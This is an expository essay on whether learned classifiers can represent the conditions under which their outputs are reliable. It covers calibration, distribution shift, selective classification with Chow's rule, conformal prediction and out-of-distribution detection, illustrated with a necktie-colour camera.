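# Whether a learned classifier can represent the conditions under which its own outputs are reliable

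## Classifiers, reliability and standard conditions

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or a species to a photograph. A learned classifier gets its behaviour from labelled examples instead of from rules a programmer writes. Its answers tend to be right in some circumstances and wrong in others. An observer's or instrument's standard conditions are the circumstances in which its reports are generally correct. Daylight, for instance, is a standard condition for judging colours by eye.

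Can a learned classifier represent its own standard conditions, or can it only detect statistical changes in its inputs? The question matters to engineers, who want systems that abstain or raise an alarm when their outputs are no longer reliable. It also matters to philosophers because some of them, above all Wilfrid Sellars, made knowledge of standard conditions part of what distinguishes an observer from a thermometer.

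### Training, accuracy and calibration

Modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes the pixel values of a photograph and computes one score for each label. A function called the softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. With a score of 2 for "blue" and 0 for "green", blue gets e²/(e² + e⁰), about 0.88, and green gets about 0.12. Engineers usually read these numbers as probabilities and take the largest as the network's confidence. The numbers add up to 1 for any input, so a network with only these two labels splits the total between blue and green even for a photograph of a red scarf.

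*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes training as a short loop. The program takes a small batch of examples, computes the network's probabilities and measures the loss, which for classifiers is normally the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. It then calculates how the loss depends on each parameter and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. For each score, the correcting signal is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. If a blue tie gets 0.88 for "blue" and 0.12 for "green", the signal is −0.12 for blue, which raises that score, and 0.12 for green, which lowers it. The only data in this calculation are pixels and labels. The light in the room affects the parameters only through its effect on the pixels, and if the light never varies during training, training gives the network no signal to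 separate the light's contribution from the object's.

In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan define accuracy as the probability that a classifier correctly labels an example sampled from a particular probability distribution. Engineers estimate it on test examples held out of training. The estimate holds for the distribution that supplied those examples, and statistical learning theory provides no guarantee for any other. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had plenty of samples from patients, and it collected blood from university students for healthy comparison. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet, but its accuracy would have been measured on a mixture of people that no clinic sees.

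Calibration is a separate property. A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, *Beyond Overconfidence*, 2025). The most popular measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides every score by one constant before the softmax. With a constant of 2, the tie's 0.88 falls to 0.73. This changes the confidence but keeps the labels in the same order, so the answers stay the same. Engineers choose the constant on held-back data, and it works well on similar data. Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce the calibration error of ConvNeXt, a recent image network, from 0.094 to 0.016.

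Like accuracy, though, calibration is an average over a distribution. Suppose a classifier is always right on photographs taken in daylight and always wrong on those taken under a lamp, and nine in ten photographs are taken in daylight. If it reports 90% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated on the mixture, but its confidence is too low in daylight and far too high under a lamp.

Experiments show that a correction fitted in one setting may help little in another. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks for satellite images, temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures barely changed the calibration error under heavy cloud (0.403 against 0.400). Hekler and colleagues found that under the most severe image corruptions, every correction they tried left a network called EVA less calibrated than no correction did. Shift does not always harm calibration, however. Recent networks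 are underconfident on familiar photographs, and shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so the two errors partly cancel. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes of scanner, population or place. For single networks, the best remedy was to add a few images unrelated to the task to the data used for the correction, though better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on familiar data.

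### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a classifier learned from and the one it is later used on. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the correct label for each input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and then used on cartoons. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines *semantic shift* as the appearance of inputs from classes that were absent in training. In an example from *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025), a cat-and-dog classifier is given an image of a fox. In *concept shift*, the correct label for the same input changes. For example, Americans have different names for soft drinks in different regions, so the right label for the same bottle depends on where the classifier is used.

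Researchers use the terms for distribution shift differently. Tamang and colleagues treat semantic and concept shift as one kind. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as independent axes, each with its own sort of detector. A detector for semantic shift should flag a bicycle when the system has no such category, and a detector for covariate shift should flag that the system is now running at night, when the categories are familiar but performance is likely to drop.

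Concept shift is the hardest of these to deal with, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) attributes this to the change happening outside the learning procedure. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the images and their proportions stay the same, but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. Nobody who sees only the images could detect the change.

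### The necktie camera

Suppose a shop owner mounts a camera over the counter, photographs a few thousand neckties in daylight, labels each one blue or green, and trains a network on the pictures. (The setting comes from Sellars's story of John, an assistant in a tie shop that has just installed electric light.) If somebody switches on a yellowish lamp one evening, three things might happen.

- **Case (a).** The lamp makes every image visibly yellower, but the labels stay right.
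- **Case (b).** The images turn yellower and the labels go wrong. The colour cast carries blue ties across the boundary that the network learned, and they come out as "green".
- **Case (c).** A particular blue tie under the lamp yields exactly the image, pixel for pixel, that a green tie yields in daylight.

The first two have real counterparts. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with many camera settings. The content of each picture stays the same, so its correct label does too. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP, a widely used network that matches images with text, labels 87.6% of the original pictures correctly, but only 49.0% when a camera on automatic exposure has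 rephotographed them. The figure is 37.7% on a later collection with more varied lighting, introduced in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025).

Some of that loss comes from exposure rather than from the light itself. Colour alone can also reduce accuracy. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) simulated errors in white balance, a camera's adjustment for the colour of the light, and six classifiers of the time each lost ten or eleven percentage points of accuracy. The photographs that CLIP still got right matter as much as the ones it got wrong, because the same kind of change in circumstances produced case (a) for some pictures and case (b) for others.

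Case (c) is physically possible. Morimoto explains in *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception* (2024) that the light reaching the eye from a surface is the product of the lamp's spectrum and the surface's reflectance at each wavelength, and that the eye reduces this light to three readings, one from each kind of colour receptor. In one of Morimoto's examples, a single surface gives readings of 1.00, 0.79 and 0.72 under orange light, and 0.49, 0.48 and 1.00 under bluish light. Countless combinations of lamp and surface can give the same three readings. An ordinary colour camera has the same problem because it also records three values at each point.

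An exact match must be far rarer for a whole photograph than for a patch of cloth, because the counter and the wall would have to match as well. Surroundings carry information about the light. Vision scientists have proposed the average colour of the scene as one cue, on the assumption that the world averages out to grey. Morimoto shows that the resulting estimate goes wrong in a scene full of green things.

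If the two ties match exactly in the image, any number that a program computes from the image alone, whether a label, a confidence or a measure of strangeness, is the same for both, and further training can't change that. Telling them apart takes information from outside the image, such as the time of day, a light meter reading or a second photograph. A second view can help a great deal. In *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?*, Morimoto, Linhares and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem, fabrics that match in the shop but clash at home. They simulated 20,132 measured surfaces and picked out the pairs that look identical at some angle although they reflect light differently. Tilting the surfaces to catch light from another direction made 88.5% of those pairs distinguishable outdoors and 81.5% indoors.

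By the definitions above, case (c) is concept shift even though nobody has redefined "blue", because an image that should be labeled "green" in daylight should be labeled "blue" under the lamp. Cases (a) and (b) can both be pure covariate shift, and the definition of covariate shift does not distinguish between them, but only (b) is a *harmful shift*, one that lowers accuracy.

### Unusual, ambiguous, untrustworthy

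People often confuse three facts about a classifier's situation. An input may be *unusual*, like a paisley tie when all the training ties were plain. A label may be *ambiguous*, as when careful people disagree about the color of a teal tie even in perfect daylight. The circumstances may make the output *untrustworthy*, as the lamp does in case (b).

Each case can occur without the others. The paisley tie may be obviously blue, and the network may label it correctly. The teal tie may resemble hundreds of training examples, and the light may be ideal. In case (c), the image is ordinary and may look like a clear instance of green, but the answer is wrong.

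The difference matters in practice because the remedies differ. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) analyses classifiers that may decline to answer and splits their shortfall from the ideal into separate terms. One is label noise, which causes even the best possible rule to err. Another is failure to rank dependable answers above undependable ones. A further term includes shift. Collecting repeated labels helps with noise but would not help with the lamp, which calls for training or adaptation that takes the new conditions into account.

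In the photographs that Baek and colleagues took, unfamiliarity is an equally poor guide to whether a classifier's output is reliable. Standard out-of-distribution scores separated ordinary test images from images of unfamiliar classes quite cleanly, but the scores for the rephotographed images were spread across the whole range between. The researchers concluded that the rephotographed images should not all be labelled in-distribution or all out-of-distribution. They favoured sorting each image by whether the particular model classifies it correctly.

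### Three senses of "represent"

Much of the disagreement about whether a classifier represents its standard conditions comes from different senses of "represent". In the weakest sense, a state of the system represents a condition if it *correlates* with it. When the lamp goes on, the average colour of every image moves towards yellow, and very likely some quantity inside the network changes too, so an engineer could use that quantity to tell whether the lamp is on. This sense is easy to satisfy, since the colour of the shop's white wall correlates with the lamp just as well.

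A stronger sense requires the system to *use* the state to guide what it does. Im and colleagues built a system that photographs a scene with up to 27 combinations of camera settings and measures how far the network's internal statistics for each shot lie from those stored for ordinary photographs. It then keeps the closest shots and takes a vote among their labels, which raises accuracy on the rephotographed pictures from 49.0% to 87.9%. The system's behaviour therefore depends on a number that tracks the quality of the viewing conditions. However, that number is only a distance, so it does not distinguish a dim room from a slow shutter.

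In the strongest sense of representing a condition, the system grasps it *as a condition* and can reason about it. A shop assistant who says that a tie only looks green because of the lamp, and carries it to the window, treats the light as something that can vary while the tie stays the same. The assistant can also work out how the lamp affects the look of curtains and which of yesterday's sales to worry about. A researcher who finds that a network's internal states encode the lighting and a philosopher who denies that the network knows anything about lighting may therefore both be right. There is dispute over how much of the assistant's competence a system needs for the strongest sense to apply.

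### Five views and four questions

There are five competing views of what a classifier needs to be reliable. The simplest is that a good confidence score is enough, because if the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, withholding the low-scoring answers can replace knowledge of the conditions. A second view equates reliability with staying inside the training distribution, so the task is to detect unfamiliar input. A third, more mathematical view holds that engineers can certify reliability by proving limits on error, provided they state assumptions about how deployment may differ from training and those assumptions are true. Sellars held that a reporter must know its standard conditions, and that anything without this knowledge merely responds. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued instead that the conditions need only hold, since a signal can carry information to a receiver that doesn't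 know what makes the signal reliable.

They differ on four questions. Do the warning signals that engineers compute indicate error, or only that an input is unfamiliar? Do models have information about their own correctness that an equally capable outsider lacks? When a system declines to answer, does that show that it represents its own reliability, or only that a number fell below a threshold? And can a system identify which condition has failed, so that it attributes the error to the lamp and not the tie?

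## The view that a good confidence score is enough

On the simplest of the five views, a classifier represents its own reliability if it has a score that ranks its answers by their chance of being right, and if it uses that ranking to decide when to answer. Poor light, a smeared lens and a colour halfway between blue and green matter to the shop only because they lower the chance that the label is right. A score that follows this chance already reflects them, even if nothing in the system corresponds to a lamp or a lens.

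Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the ability to know what you don't know as "a rudimentary kind of self-awareness". A selective classifier's confidence score not only correlates with reliability but also determines whether it answers. Supporters of the view can therefore question whether a richer grasp of the conditions for reliability would have any further practical use. Their best argument comes from decision theory, where the chance of error is the only thing about an input that bears on whether to answer it.

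### Chow's rule

In 1957 C. K. Chow, an early researcher on machines that read printed characters, studied the option of abstaining, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimum rule. Suppose a right answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a penalty of c. If the top label has probability p of being right, answering with it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, while abstaining always has a penalty of c. Answering is therefore better when p is above 1 − c. Every other label has a lower probability of being right and so a higher expected penalty.

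With an abstention loss of 0.2, the camera should answer only if the top label's probability is at least 0.8. For the tie that got 0.88 for "blue", answering has an expected loss of 0.12, so the camera should answer. If temperature scaling lowers that probability to 0.73, the expected loss rises to 0.27 and the camera should abstain. The label is "blue" both times, so the right decision depends on which probability is closer to the true chance that "blue" is correct.

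Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the rule for when some mistakes are worse than others. A label's expected loss is the loss from each possible mistake times its probability, added up. The classifier should choose the label with the lowest expected loss, and answer if that is below the loss for abstaining. Suppose calling a green tie "blue" has a loss of 5 and the opposite mistake has a loss of 1. The tie with 0.88 for blue then has an expected loss of 0.60 under the label "blue" and 0.88 under "green". Both exceed the loss for abstaining, 0.2, so now the camera should abstain.

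With two labels, the more probable one has a probability of at least 0.5. If both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, choosing that label incurs at most half the penalty on average, so abstaining doesn't help when its own penalty is at least half that of an error. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) proves a corresponding result for classifiers that learn from a limited number of examples. When the penalty for abstaining is that high, the option to abstain doesn't improve the best performance that any learner can guarantee.

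### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), where f assigns labels and g is 1 for the inputs the system answers and 0 for the rest. In practice, g usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, which is the average of g. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. It equals the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly, divided by coverage.

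Suppose that 100 ties pass under the camera, that their probabilities take three values, and that these probabilities are correct.

| Probability of the top label | Ties | Expected cost of answering all of them | Cost of abstaining on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 60 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.90 | 25 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.60 | 15 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Answering everything gives a total loss of 9.7, and answering nothing gives 20. Under Chow's rule, the classifier answers for the 85 ties above the threshold and abstains on the other 15, for a total loss of 6.7. Coverage is 85% and selective risk is 3.7/85, or about 4.4%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would cut selective risk to 2% but leave 40 ties without a label. The risk–coverage curve shows all such trade-offs for one classifier and one score.

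Often nobody can assign a loss to an abstention, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. An engineer can instead limit selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The best strategy picks the label with the lowest expected loss and answers if that loss is below a threshold. If the loss equals the threshold, the strategy may have to choose at random whether to answer.

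The score therefore doesn't have to be a probability. It only has to sort inputs in the same order as their expected loss, and Franc and colleagues call a score that does this a proper uncertainty score. An engineer who has one only needs to find the cut-off for abstaining. If the order is wrong, abstaining more often can make results worse. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) studies when each case applies in ranking systems that may fall back on a default ranking when their confidence is low.

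### Thresholds with a guarantee

The right threshold depends on the distribution of inputs, which nobody knows exactly, so engineers estimate the threshold from labelled examples held out of training. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method starts with a trained classifier, any confidence score, a target for selective risk and a small tolerated probability of failure. It sorts the held-out examples by score and tries a threshold in the middle. It then counts the errors above the threshold and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate there. If the bound is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so a few thousand examples need about a dozen steps. The method divides the tolerated failure probability among these steps.

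The bound is the true error rate at which observing so few errors would be very unlikely. Suppose a single threshold accepts 500 examples with no errors, and the engineer tolerates a 0.001 probability that the bound fails. If the true error rate were b, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − b)^500. This equals 0.001 when b is about 0.014, so the engineer can promise a selective risk of at most 1.4%.

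Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with the same failure probability on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their network labelled 93.5% of the images correctly when it answered all of them. With a target of 1% selective risk, it answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. Coverage fell further on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, a 2% target reduced coverage to 21%.

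These results used the largest softmax probability as the confidence score. The researchers also tried a more elaborate score, computed by running the network many times with random units switched off and measuring how much the output varies. The two scores did equally well on the CIFAR collections. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, the selective risk at 60% coverage was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the elaborate one.

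A small held-out set limits how low an error rate can be guaranteed. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared five scores on CIFAR-10 and split a 5% failure allowance among 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. At that strictness, certifying a threshold at 5% risk requires at least 171 accepted examples, even if none are wrong. With 1,000 labelled images, a score based on how widely the softmax spreads its probability accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong. With 250 labelled images, neither the distance from typical training features nor a score combining that distance with confidence could certify the 5% target.

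Applying a threshold can show that a score is useless. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) used costs of 0 for a correct routing, 1 for a deferral and 5 for an error, which puts the break-even probability of a correct routing at 0.8. For four trained classifiers, thresholds chosen on calibration data lowered the total cost. In seven set-ups that prompted a language model instead, the break-even rule deferred every ticket, which prevented errors but left no tickets routed automatically.

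### Learning when to abstain

These methods add a threshold to a classifier trained to classify every input. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) instead trained the classifier and the abstention rule together. They compare joint training to an exam on ten topics in which students answer five questions of their choice. A student who knows the format beforehand can concentrate on the five easiest topics.

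SelectiveNet has a shared body of layers and three outputs, called heads. The first head predicts the label. The second, the selection head, produces a number between 0 and 1, and the system answers if this exceeds a threshold. The main part of the loss is the average error on the training examples, weighted by the selection head's output. On its own, this would reward a network for answering almost nothing, so the loss also includes a penalty that grows with the square of any shortfall from a target coverage. The third head, an auxiliary one used only during training, has to label every example, which stops the network from specialising in an easy subset before it has learned useful features.

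Differentiating the training objective without its penalty term shows that training lowers the selection head's output for any example whose loss is above the current average for the selected examples, and raises it for the others. If the training set contained many lamp-lit photographs and the network kept mislabelling them, the head would learn to reject yellowish images, even if no engineer had identified lamp light as a problem. It would not learn this from a training set with no lamp-lit photographs.

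On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 0.32% at 70% coverage, against 0.42% for a threshold on the largest softmax probability. At 95% coverage, the figures were 4.16% and 4.55%. But the actual coverage needed correction, since a network trained for 75% coverage classified 80% of the test images, and only 64% passed a softmax threshold set on the training data. Engineers can fix this with unlabelled images, because counting the inputs that pass a threshold doesn't require labels.

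### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels rather than choosing one label or abstaining, and guarantees that the set contains the right label with at least a chosen probability, say 90%. The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition. The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the network.

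Suppose the shop owner labels 99 fresh ties and records, for each, 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the hundredth tie is exchangeable with these, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If the ninetieth-lowest number on the owner's list is 0.7, the set of labels for the new tie should include every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A tie with 0.88 for blue gets the set {blue}. A tie with 0.60 for blue gets {blue, green}, which the shop can treat as an abstention.

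The 90% applies to all the sets taken together, not to the single-label answers alone. If 60 of every 100 ties get both labels, those sets can't be wrong, and all ten permitted misses may fall among the other 40, an error rate of 25%. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, also points out that conformal methods control an average and don't directly guarantee any particular prediction. Ortiz mentions a two-stage method that addresses the problem with single-label answers by filtering out uncertain inputs before building sets for the rest.

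### How far real scores fall short

The guarantees hold even for a poor score, but the coverage may then be tiny. To judge the scores, Rabanser and Papernot compared them with a perfect ordering, in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Suppose the camera labels 90 of 100 ties correctly. With a perfect ordering, it could answer up to 90 of them without error. To answer 95, it would have to include five wrong labels, so its accuracy could be at most 90/95, or about 0.947. In general, if accuracy at full coverage is a, the upper bound on accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c when c > a.

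The selective-classification gap is the difference between this bound and the accuracy the system achieves. If the camera is right on 92% of the ties it answers at 95% coverage, its gap is 2.7 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot proved that the gap is at most the sum of several terms. Besides label noise and shift, these include model capacity, which matters when the network is too simple to come close to the best possible rule, and sample size. The sample-size term halves when the number of test examples quadruples. The ranking term is the classifier's accuracy on the inputs that would be accepted if they were ranked perfectly by its chance of being right, minus its accuracy on the inputs accepted using the score.

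Calibration has little effect on the ranking term. Many recalibration methods apply an increasing function to each confidence, so that 0.95 might become 0.90 and 0.90 might become 0.82. The order stays the same, so at any given coverage the system answers exactly the same inputs as before. Recalibration can still matter to someone who applies Chow's rule with a fixed threshold of 0.8, since it changes how many inputs clear the threshold.

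Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because it preserves the order of inputs with two labels but can change it with three or more. For example, if one photograph's top score leads a single serious rival by 1 and another's leads two equal rivals by 1.8, their confidences are 73% and 75%. Dividing all the scores by 2 changes these to 62% and 55%, which reverses the order. The effect is small in practice. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* likewise found that a rising-curve correction could repair average probabilities without consistently improving the ranking.

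Ranking inputs better requires new information about each one, which an ensemble can provide. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their probabilities. Suppose one network gives each of two ties a 0.90 probability of being blue. Four other networks give the first tie values close to 0.90, but give the second 0.55, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.45. The averages are about 0.90 and 0.60, so under Chow's rule the classifier now answers only for the first tie. In Rabanser and Papernot's comparison, ensembles of five networks reduced the gap more than any other method. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, so Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, used copies of a single network saved at different stages of its training. This also produced a strong score for deciding when to abstain.

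Rabanser and Papernot add a test that suits this view well, in which a second model is trained to predict which answers the classifier will get wrong. Little ranking error remains unless the second model does this better than the classifier's own confidence, in which case the confidence is missing information about which answers are wrong. For the earlier classifier that is always right in daylight, always wrong under the lamp and always 90% confident, a second model could predict every error from the overall colour of the image alone, provided it had been trained on labelled photographs taken under the lamp.

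### The likelihood-ratio rule

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, treat abstention as a hypothesis test of whether the classifier's answer is right or wrong. Let p_c(x) be the probability density of input x among the inputs the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that, of all the rules that discard a given share of the right answers, the one that lets the fewest wrong answers through accepts x when the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x) is above a threshold.

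This agrees with Chow's rule. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an answer is right are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the classifier's overall odds of being right. A camera with 90% accuracy has overall odds of 9 to 1. If an image is of a kind twice as common among the errors as among the right answers, its ratio is 0.5 and its odds are 4.5 to 1. That is a probability of 82%, just high enough for the camera to answer. Any score that rises and falls with the ratio ranks inputs in the same order, so it is equally good for selecting them.

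Heng and Soh proved that the largest softmax probability is such a score if it equals the true chance of being right for each input. This condition is much stronger than calibration on average, because a constant confidence of 90% is calibrated on average whenever the classifier is right on 90% of inputs, but it gives no way to rank those inputs by reliability.

Heng and Soh also built scores that do not rely on the softmax. A common measure of unfamiliarity is the distance between an input's internal features and those of the nearest training examples. They instead took the difference between the distance to the nearest examples that the classifier had labelled correctly and the distance to the nearest that it had labelled wrongly. On ImageNet, with a version of CLIP, this reduced selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 10.5% to 4.6%, compared with 9.1% for the largest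 softmax probability. Past mistakes evidently contain information about errors that closeness to the training data does not. Combining the new score with the margin between the network's top two scores gave the best result, 4.0%, and also the best average when they mixed in sketches, artworks and other altered images.

### The objection from the lamp

Every one of these guarantees assumes that deployment resembles the data used for calibration, and calculating the score doesn't check whether that is true. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound requires the held-out examples and the later inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal prediction requires exchangeability. Gogulapati states that the certificate doesn't extend to individual images or to arbitrary shift. Heng and Soh define their two densities broadly enough to include shifted inputs, but estimating them still requires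 labelled examples.

Suppose the lamp is on and the camera labels a blue tie "green" with a score of 0.95. Chow's rule compares an expected cost of 0.05 for answering with a cost of 0.20 for abstaining, so the camera answers. If its true chance of being right under the lamp is 0.10, the rule has been applied correctly to a wrong score, and the expected cost of answering is 0.90. Over 100 such ties, the shop's expected cost is 90 if the camera always answers and 20 if it always abstains.

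Smaller errors in the estimated probabilities also do harm. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when such errors are present, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If lamplight made "green" less reliable but didn't affect "blue", a stricter threshold for "green" would help, but the shop owner would need labelled photographs from the evening to set it.

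Ortiz tested an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on multiple-choice questions about videos. With up to 18 frames from each video, a confidence threshold cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4% while the system still answered 63.7% of the questions. When Ortiz cut the evidence to six frames, the error rate on answered questions remained about 9%, and the share of questions answered fell to 53.7%. The confidences did respond to the missing frames, although the median stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that the model does not know when it does not know, but the threshold worked better than that conclusion suggests.

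Defenders of the view can reply that the problem under the lamp is only that the score is bad. They claimed that a system represents its reliability *if* its score ranks its answers by their chance of being right, and this score doesn't do that under the lamp. The shop owner can improve the score by photographing ties in the evening, labeling them and adding them to the calibration data. This reply is sound in case (b). The yellow cast is visible in the image, so a score fitted to the new data can fall when the cast appears, and the camera will abstain without needing a concept of a lamp.

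The reply is weaker in case (c), where the two ties get the same score because their images are identical. At best, that score can be an average of their chances of being classified correctly, weighted by how often each situation arises, and the right average changes when the shop starts to open later. A light meter would help, but somebody would first have to realise that the lighting matters. The overall guarantee may not reveal the problem either. If lamp-lit photographs of customers who come in after dark make up 2% of the answered inputs, the camera can get all of them wrong and still meet a 5% limit on selective risk.

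Chow proposed a check that needs no labels. Correct probabilities imply a definite rate of abstention, so an engineer can compare the rate a model predicts with the one that occurs. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints a paper by Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell that develops this check into formal statistical tests. If the shop expects confidence to fall below 0.8 for 15 ties in 100, and one evening it does so for 40, something has changed. Fukunaga and Kessell also warn that error rates calculated from abstentions come out too low when engineers estimate the model from data, as they nearly always must. The check also examines only how the confidences are distributed, so if the lamp makes the camera label blue ties green with the same confidence, 15 ties in 100 will still fall below 0.8 and the camera will pass.

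## The view that reliability means staying within the training distribution

The guarantees for selective classifiers hold only if the deployment data resemble the data used to set the threshold. On the second of the five views, the main task is to check this resemblance. The training distribution is the classifier's standard condition, and a system represents its own reliability by detecting inputs from outside that distribution.

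One argument for this view is that test accuracy is evidence only about inputs like those in the test. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) points out that standard training assumes the inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and that the resulting networks tend to be overconfident on inputs from outside that distribution. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a remedy that Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994. A second model estimates how densely the training inputs cover each region of the input space, and the system does not classify inputs from low-density regions, because the classifier probably saw too few examples there to decide reliably.

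The view is also attractive in practice because engineers can't list everything that might go wrong and have no labelled examples of most of it. A yellow lamp, a smeared lens and a scarf in place of a tie would all change the image, so a single alarm for unfamiliar images might catch all three. Chow's label-free check missed the lamp if the confidences kept their usual spread, but a detector that examines the image itself could still pick up the yellow cast.

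Detectors of this kind compute a score S(x) for each input x and accept the input if S(x) is at least some threshold λ. Engineers typically choose λ so that the detector accepts about 95% of familiar inputs (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *AOE*). This method requires no unfamiliar examples, but the detector wrongly rejects about one familiar input in twenty.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

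The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, S(x) = max_k p_k(x), which selective classifiers also use. People who use it hope the network will spread its probability over several labels when none of them fits.

The energy score uses the network's scores f_k(x) before the softmax:

S(x) = log Σ_k e^{f_k(x)}

The largest f_k(x) dominates the sum, so S(x) is high when at least one label has strong support. (The energy itself is the negative of this number.)

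Suppose the network gives a tie a score of 2 for "blue" and 0 for "green", and gives a red scarf −3 and −5. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 2 both times, so each item gets 0.88 for "blue". But the energy score S is log(e² + e⁰), or about 2.13, for the tie and log(e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or about −2.87, for the scarf. With a threshold of 0, the detector accepts the tie and flags the scarf.

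Real networks don't necessarily give foreign inputs such low scores. Also, the training loss depends only on differences between scores, so training doesn't directly set their overall level.

### Distances in feature space

The layers before a network's output layer turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The features of training images in the same class usually form a cluster, and a detector can measure how far a new image's features are from these clusters.

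The Mahalanobis method computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the features vary within a class and which of them vary together. If z is the feature vector of the new input, the score is

S(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives a deviation more weight in directions where familiar inputs vary little.

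Suppose the tie network has only two features, which vary independently within each class with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The blue ties average (4, 1) and the green ties (−4, 1). Two new ties, with features (7, 1) and (4, 2.5), are both closest to the blue mean. The first differs from it by 3 in the first feature, which gives a squared distance of 3²/2² = 2.25. The second differs by 1.5 in the second feature, which gives 1.5²/0.5² = 9. The second tie is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but in a direction where blue ties vary much less. If blue ties follow a bell curve in each feature, about a third of them have a larger squared distance than the first tie and only about 1% have a larger one than the second. A detector set to accept 95% of familiar ties would accept the first and flag the second.

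Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, describe a recent refinement, Mahalanobis++, which first rescales every feature vector to length 1.

The nearest-neighbour method drops the class means and uses the distance to the k-th closest training example, S(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖. It makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters. If the blue ties formed two groups, silk and wool, their mean could fall in an empty gap between the groups. An input in that gap would get the best Mahalanobis score even though it resembled no training tie, but its nearest-neighbour score would be poor. However, the system has to store the features of its training examples.

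### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure changes the network itself. During training, engineers add images that belong to none of the classes and train the network to be undecided about them. The loss becomes

L = L_CE(f(x), y) + α · L_CE(f(x′), u)

where L_CE is the usual classification loss, x is a training example with label y, x′ is an outlier, u gives every label the same probability, and α sets the weight of the second term. The shop owner could photograph scarves, hands and the bare counter, and train the network to give each picture 0.5 for "blue" and 0.5 for "green".

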